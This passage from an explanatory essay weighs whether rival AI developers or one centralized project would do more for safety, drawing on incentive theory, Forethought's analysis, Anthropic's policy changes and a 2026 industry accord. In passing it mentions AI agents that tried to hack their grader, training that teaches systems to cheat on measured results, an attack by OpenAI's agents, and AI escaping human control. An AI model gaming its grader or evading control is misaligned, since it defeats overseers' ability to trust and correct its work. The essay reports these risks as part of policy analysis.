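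A state project could operate without customers or shareholders, but it would still face political pressure. Forethought argues that if a government merged its AI projects to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment might be politically harder, even with a longer lead. The project and the government would also become less independent of each other. Officials who had staked their reputations on the project's success might be reluctant to hear that it was unsafe.

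An international consortium would take more of the world's losses into account, but it would be harder to supervise. If ten members share the benefits equally, a member that pays for an inspection gets only a tenth of its value, so each has a reason to leave inspections to the others. Managers answering to ten inattentive governments could get away with little effort. But governments that distrust one another have a reason to send inspectors, and those inspections could replace some of the scrutiny that rivals would have provided. All of this is inference from general theory, because no consortium has run a leading AI project.

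Internal rules could supply some of the pressure that rivals would otherwise provide. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes board-approved limits on the authority of AI systems that do research, with closer oversight as those systems speed up the research. It also recommends planning for what to do if the project discovers an unacceptable risk or insiders try to seize power. Forethought objects to relying on such checks because they are a matter of policy. A powerful project may be able to ignore its own rules and carry on, without the risk of going out of business that a company runs by ignoring its competitors.

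### When AI systems do the research

Theories of slack describe people who get tired, value their leisure and avoid arguments, but AI systems now do a growing share of the research. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing far faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with people doing 75 days of the work and AI systems the other 25, one step after another. If the people do a quarter less work each day, the project takes 125 days. If AI systems did 90 of the 100 days, the same slack would add only about three days. So human slack will probably slow research less as AI takes over more of it.

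That calculation assumes somebody starts the project. People still decide whether to investigate a worrying result or withdraw a profitable system. A manager who wants a quiet life can put off these decisions just as easily when an AI system would do the work that follows.

Automation also makes the owner's motives more important. A developer that can turn computing power directly into research has to divide that power among alignment, capability work and paying customers. If the owner has little to gain from alignment work that only helps prevent catastrophe, and so gives it little computing power, even hard-working staff won't be able to do much of it.

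The problem of hidden effort may return in another form. Like the bonuses that Holmstrom and Milgrom studied, training that rewards an AI system only for measured results could teach it to neglect everything else, or to cheat. The agents that tried to hack their grader were working hard. An owner can compare the work of many copies of a model more cheaply than the work of many scientists, but copies share the same faults, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The results still have to be checked, and if a human checks them, the older theories of slack apply to that person.

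### One project or several?

The economic question is part of a wider debate over whether governments should combine AI projects. Supporters hope that a single project would end the race among Western companies. Pooling the companies' computing power could extend their lead over China, giving the project time to pause when its systems became dangerous. A single project might also be easier to protect from theft.

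Forethought doubts that these benefits would be large. Teams within one project could still race each other, and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less, which would offset some of the gain from pooling computers. It might also attract more serious attempts at theft. Forethought worries most that a single project closely tied to the government would concentrate so much power that a small group could seize permanent control. Its best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, though it is very uncertain.

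That judgement depends partly on how likely an AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which it acknowledges is lower than many estimates. Critics reply that if this danger is much greater, it could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They also argue that every independent project adds another chance that someone will build a disastrous system. If five projects each independently had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23%. The increase would be smaller if the projects used the same methods and so tended to fail together. A single project might also create many chances of disaster by building many systems.

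Another objection to having several projects is that they are less secure, because a thief needs to break into only the weakest one. Some critics even see slower capability research as an advantage of centralization. They cite nuclear fusion, where they believe progress slowed after most of the money went to a single design. But fusion might have been slow anyway because it was hard, and that difficulty may be why the field became centralized.

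Others think rivalry can improve safety. Forethought suggests that competitors might publish safety research to look more responsible, or build safer systems where customers can tell the difference. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When candidates chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei says, they were asked to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few did, other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Amodei thinks this pressure is strongest when the leading company applies it, but admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

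By this argument, researchers at an uncontested project would have less power to demand better practices, because they would have no comparable employer to leave for. Companies also gain recruits only from safety work that applicants have heard about, which may exclude the dullest and most secret work. The evidence comes from a chief executive whose strategy depends on the claim, so it shows that the mechanism is plausible but not how strong it is.

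Forethought concludes that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One of its proposals would limit a central project to basic training and safety testing, and let private companies adapt and sell its models. Those companies would still compete on commercial alignment, which customers can partly judge, but most of the alignment work that matters only for preventing catastrophes would be left to a central project with no rivals.

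Companies could also centralize voluntarily. Felstead quotes OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI's staff would still have to agree that a rival met that description.

### What competing developers do now

In September 2026 Karpf described a handful of lightly regulated companies racing for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

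Rivalry of this kind had already affected Anthropic's safety policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that promise in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review.

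Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered developers' safety commitments worthless.

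Seven months later, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace across the industry, citing AI's growing role in building its own successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic committed at once to admitting outside evaluators, but left limits on speed to agreements between companies and governments. This fits the race models, because a developer loses much less ground by admitting evaluators than by slowing down alone. Competition law is another obstacle because, as Felstead explains, developers may avoid cooperating on safety for fear of antitrust action. An agreement to delay products could look like an illegal restriction of output.

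Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company currently winning. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include speed limits, but he still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

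On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the findings. Some of them were already taking such measures. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). He also expected the companies to watch one another, saying "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). A project without peers would have no other companies to police it.

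Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and argues that it will therefore not slow the race. In Gan's model, if audits led all three labs to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not offset part of the extra safety by racing faster. With the same share of computing power for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. The model doesn't measure how well the audits would work, so they could be more or less useful than this suggests.

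Anthropic's conduct is reasonable evidence that rivals make it harder to pause, since the company gave up its promise to pause alone and then asked everyone to slow down together. But a company may not state all its reasons. Without rivals, Anthropic would lose one argument against pausing, but its investors and customers could still object. We also can't tell from its current behaviour how it would use the time gained by a pause, because its staff and policies have developed in a competitive market. Some of its safety practices may exist partly because it competes for researchers who want them, and could weaken if those researchers had nowhere else to go.
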